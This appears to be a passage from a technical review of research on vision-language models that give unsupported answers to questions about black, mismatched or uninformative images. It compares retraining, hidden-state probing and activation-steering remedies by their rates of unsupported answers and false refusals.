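The formula for the penalty for ignoring the image is a mathematical result, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that training permits a model to ignore the image. Current models do use images for many questions, since they are far more accurate on scanned documents when given the image. The lack of invalid examples explains more, because even a model that read every valid image perfectly could still answer a question about a black one. The averaging formula is an assumption about what the model does in that case, and no experiment has tested it directly.

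Experiments provide good evidence that the training examples matter. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples and tested each version on 500 questions. The middle three columns of the table give the share of invalid items that received unsupported answers.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, different domain | Valid: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
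| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and different domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Valid and same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and all three invalid kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

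Training on valid examples alone made the model answer almost everything. Part of this effect may come from learning to reply briefly, since instructing the original model to answer directly had a similar effect. Adding black images to the training data eliminated errors on black images but hardly helped with wrong images. Training on wrong images from the same domain also helped with wrong images from a different domain, which are easier to reject.

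The last row shows that general practice in refusing is not enough. The model in that row learned to decline unanswerable questions about correct images but still answered most questions about black or wrong ones. It did better than the version trained only on valid examples but worse than the original model.

### A signal that the reply does not show

He and Chen's evidence for the third explanation comes from hidden states, which they also used to audit benchmarks for giveaway cues. Using VAD-R's 1,226 training questions, they calculated the average hidden state for valid questions and the average for invalid ones. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new question's position along it gives a score:

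*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* ÷ *σ*

Here *h* is the question's hidden state, *c* is the midpoint between the averages, *d* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and *σ* is the spread of the training questions along *d*. A question with a positive score falls on the valid side.

He and Chen tested the scores on 326 other questions. At layer 31 of 36 in the 3B model, the scores separated valid from invalid questions with an AUROC of 92.0% when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable. When the prompt contained only the question, the same direction gave 90.0%, and the 7B model reached 94.0%. But when given only the questions, the two models declined just 13.3% and 18.5% of the invalid ones.

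*TRAPSBench* reports a similar result for videos. A classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B for one set of physics scenes could recognize missing evidence in another, with an AUROC of up to 91%. This figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers used the answers for the second set to choose the best layer. They also made the model abstain more or less often by changing its hidden states along a single direction in one layer.

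In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a different signal that would show whether a model's reply to a real image depends on that image. They ran two open models with and without each image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its reply to the real image a mirage. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled its reply to the real image as using the image. To limit clues from the wording, they compared slightly reworded versions of the same question about the same image.

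Linear classifiers trained on these pairs predicted the label from the models' main hidden states with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the replies scored 45% to 67%, so the hidden states probably contained something beyond the wording, though in one comparison the gap was only about one percentage point. A classifier that used the difference between the states with and without the image scored 71% to 97%. Some of that accuracy may be circular, because the label depends on how similar the two replies are, and the hidden states come partly from the words of those replies, so similar replies would produce similar states anyway.

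Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages occur because the model forms a false internal picture, and others because it answers from the wording without forming one. Their results are only correlations, because they did not change the hidden states to see whether the replies changed.

### Whether a readable signal means that the model "knows"

If a classifier can predict a question's validity from a model's hidden states, those states contain information correlated with validity, but they may not represent validity itself. More than half of VAD-R's invalid questions concern details that are too small or low in resolution, so the direction the classifier uses might represent "hard to see" instead of "the image does not support an answer".

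Models may lack a general signal for missing evidence, since such a signal should carry over to other kinds of invalid question, and the results show only limited transfer. He and Chen's best trained 3B model separated valid from invalid questions with an AUROC of 93.0% on VAD-R, but only 57.2% on TUBench and 57.7% on UNK-VQA. Kim and colleagues, using the older model InstructBLIP, did no better on UNK-VQA even after training their classifiers on it, though the dataset's many confusing questions may partly explain this. *TRAPSBench* found some transfer between scenes with hidden outcomes, but the directions for unpredictable scenes were almost at right angles to the others, which suggests a separate signal.

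Kim and colleagues also tested whether relying on the right part of an image means a model has enough evidence to answer. They used other models to find the part of each picture relevant to the question and painted over it. InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was clearly using the relevant part. But the size of the fall was no better than chance at distinguishing valid from invalid questions (AUROC 50.0%). This makes sense because a model can base the answer "brown" entirely on the horse even when the horse is only a dark outline that does not show its color.

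The information may also be present without affecting the reply. He and Chen trained the 3B model so that its score while answering would match its score when judging whether a question was answerable. Adding this to ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct decisions only from 76.7% to 77.3%. *TRAPSBench* changed the hidden states directly, which is better evidence that a direction in them affects the reply. But that direction might control a general tendency to decline, so a fair test would check whether the change affects invalid questions more than valid ones.

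The best reason to say that a model "knows" is that it can often report the problem when asked, as the separate-question test on VAD-R showed. That result doesn't depend on a classifier trained on the correct labels. It supports the claim that these models can recognize many cases of missing evidence when that is their task, but it doesn't show that they make the same judgement before every ordinary answer.

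### Adding the missing cases to training

Ahmed and colleagues call their remedy TIDE, short for Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence. The first stage trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than four other candidates. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, each with its correct image, a black image and two wrong images. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given any of the other three, for example with "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank."

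They applied this recipe to ten open models, some with more than one random seed, producing 15 trained versions. Unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% of invalid items to 2.9–18.1%, but false abstention increased and varied widely between runs. The next table shows the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differ only in the random seed. The last column gives the discrimination measure *d′*, with every reply that passed counted as a refusal.

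| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Invalid: unsupported answer | Valid: declined | Valid: correct | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% | 2.07 |
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% | 2.87 |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% | 2.31 |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% | 2.25 |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% | 2.64 |

Seeds 1 and 2 look best on invalid items, but they have the lowest *d′* of the trained versions and decline about a quarter of the valid questions. Seed 0 is much better at telling invalid items from valid ones. The *d′* values are rough because they combine black images with much harder cases. The overall record of 2.9% belongs to a version of another model, InternVL3-8B, that declined an even larger share of the valid questions (44.3%).

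Much of the difference between seeds was in how readily the model declined. Both refusal sentences begin with the same word, so Ahmed and colleagues could make refusals more or less likely by adjusting that word's score. On a separate set of 500 questions, making refusals less likely lowered seed 2's false abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its unsupported answer rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted seed 0 to the same false abstention rate, its unsupported answer rate was 11.9%, nearly equal to seed 2's.

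The theory behind TIDE explains the second stage better than the first. Ahmed and colleagues proved that a particular comparison between right and wrong images would rule out models that ignore the image. But training with that comparison barely changed the error rate, and the first stage uses a simpler comparison that the proof does not cover. With seed 2, the second stage alone produced unsupported answers about as often as both stages together (6.1% versus 6.0%), with less false abstention (22.2% versus 29.2%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the added examples.

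### Making the model decide before it answers

Rep2Act, short for representation-to-action, is He and Chen's attempt to connect the internal signal to the reply. The model first writes a letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then an explanation and a reply that fit the letter. Two sources determine the letter:

*P*(A) = *α* × *P*(A from the hidden states) + (1 − *α*) × *P*(A from the model's next word)

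A small classifier supplies the first probability, and the second comes from the scores the model gives to the two letters. The 3B version weights both equally (*α* = 0.5), and the model writes A if the result is at least 0.5.

One part of the training loss widens the gap between the scores of the right and wrong letters. Another makes the correct explanation and reply more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one, so that the model does not write U and then answer anyway. The training data are VAD-R's training questions and 3,406 examples from two other datasets, including invalid questions from VizWiz.

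On VAD-R's test questions, Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. He and Chen also fine-tuned the 3B model on ordinary target replies, without the letter or the special losses.

| Training of the 3B model | Invalid: declined | Valid: answered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 100% | 56.7% |
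| Short replies | 28.0% | 98.0% | 63.0% |
| Short replies with reasoning | 73.3% | 81.3% | 77.3% |
| Detailed replies | 63.3% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Rep2Act | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with detailed replies produced 21 of the 30 points of improvement, and Rep2Act added the other nine or so. The model now declines 13.3% of the valid questions, up from none. It appears to decline much less often on ordinary tests. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point, so the model cannot have refused many questions it would have answered correctly.

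### Steering without retraining

The method in *Dr. No* changes a model's hidden states while it reads the prompt, without changing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a few active features out of many possible ones. The researchers looked for features that were active when the model LLaVA-1.6 correctly chose "Unanswerable" and others that were active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the top three of the first kind and weakened the top three of the second. The change is larger when the input already activates the features linked to abstention, so it should interfere less with valid questions.

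The table compares steering with an instruction to abstain and with the best of six methods that reject answers when the model's measured uncertainty is high. The UNK-VQA figures are harmonic means and the MM-UPD figures are paired scores, both in percent.

| Test | Original | Steering | Best uncertainty method | Instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 11.5 |
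| MM-UPD, absent answer | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible options | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 52.3 |

Steering improved every score but was the best method only on UNK-VQA and incompatible images. It did worst, relative to the alternatives, when the right option was missing, even though the examples used to find the features included such questions. *Dr. No* suggests that the features mostly detect mismatches between parts of the input, whereas the image, question and remaining options still fit together when the right option is removed. The paper concludes that no single signal controls abstention.

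On UNK-VQA, steering lowered accuracy on valid questions from 37.5% to 31.5% and raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 50.3%. It therefore eliminated 16% of the model's correct answers to valid questions and 26% of its answers to invalid ones. Random refusal would reduce both by the same proportion, so steering did somewhat better than chance, but it only weakly separated valid questions from invalid ones.

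### Telling a real gain from learned refusal

To check directly whether refusals depend on the image, Ahmed and colleagues asked 500 questions with both the correct image and a wrong one from the same domain. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with the correct image and declined with the wrong one in 1.0% of cases, and the TIDE version with seed 2 did so in 56.0%. But the trained version declined with both images in another 27.4%. Those refusals count as correct on the invalid items, even though the model also refused when the image was right.

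Ahmed and colleagues also compared TIDE with a detector that needs no retraining. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reject poor matches before the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer. With false abstention held to 10%, this setup gave unsupported answers to 10.0% of the invalid items, about the same as TIDE's 10.3% with seed 2. But TIDE answered 54.0% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the original model with the detector. On the full test, the researchers could match false abstention rates for 13 of the 15 trained versions. TIDE gave clearly fewer unsupported answers in nine of these comparisons and clearly more in one.

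Blurring valid images tests whether a model declines more often as the visual evidence gets worse. As blur increased, a model trained with only TIDE's second stage went from declining 22.2% of questions to declining 74.8%, while its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 14.8%. The original model's refusals rose only from 9.8% to 27.4%. The trained model's refusals therefore depended on the image, although some at light blur were probably unnecessary.

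New datasets are a harder test, but it matters whether they contain new kinds of invalid question. The model applied what it had learned to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues retrained it ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten subject areas, unsupported answers in the omitted areas averaged 9.0%, barely more than the 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a general benchmark to which they added black and wrong images, TIDE reduced unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on valid questions stayed about the same.

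The training did not carry over as well to new kinds of question. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models depend on what an image shows, TIDE scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference well within chance. Transfer was also poor in the other direction. A version trained on an existing dataset of questions with false premises about correct images still gave unsupported answers to 73.9% of the items with black or wrong images. Models seem to learn to decline questions with wrong images largely separately from questions with false premises.

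He and Chen tested Rep2Act on TUBench, whose code, geometry and table questions differ greatly from VAD-R's photographs. They report the F1 score for invalid questions, which is the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were correct and the share of invalid questions that the model declined. The 3B model's average F1 rose from 29.6% to 53.3%, just above GPT-4o's 52.2%. However, a program that declined every question would average about 65%, more than any model in the comparison scored, because F1 gives no credit for answering valid questions.

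Accuracy is more informative here, and it rose from 59.2% to 64.9%. The largest gain, from 55.3% to 71.8%, was on the table questions, where a covered cell reveals which items are invalid. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. When He and Chen gave the model UNK-VQA's questions without a hint that declining was possible, Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions from 50.6% to 55.4%, compared with the 53.8% that declining every question would have scored.
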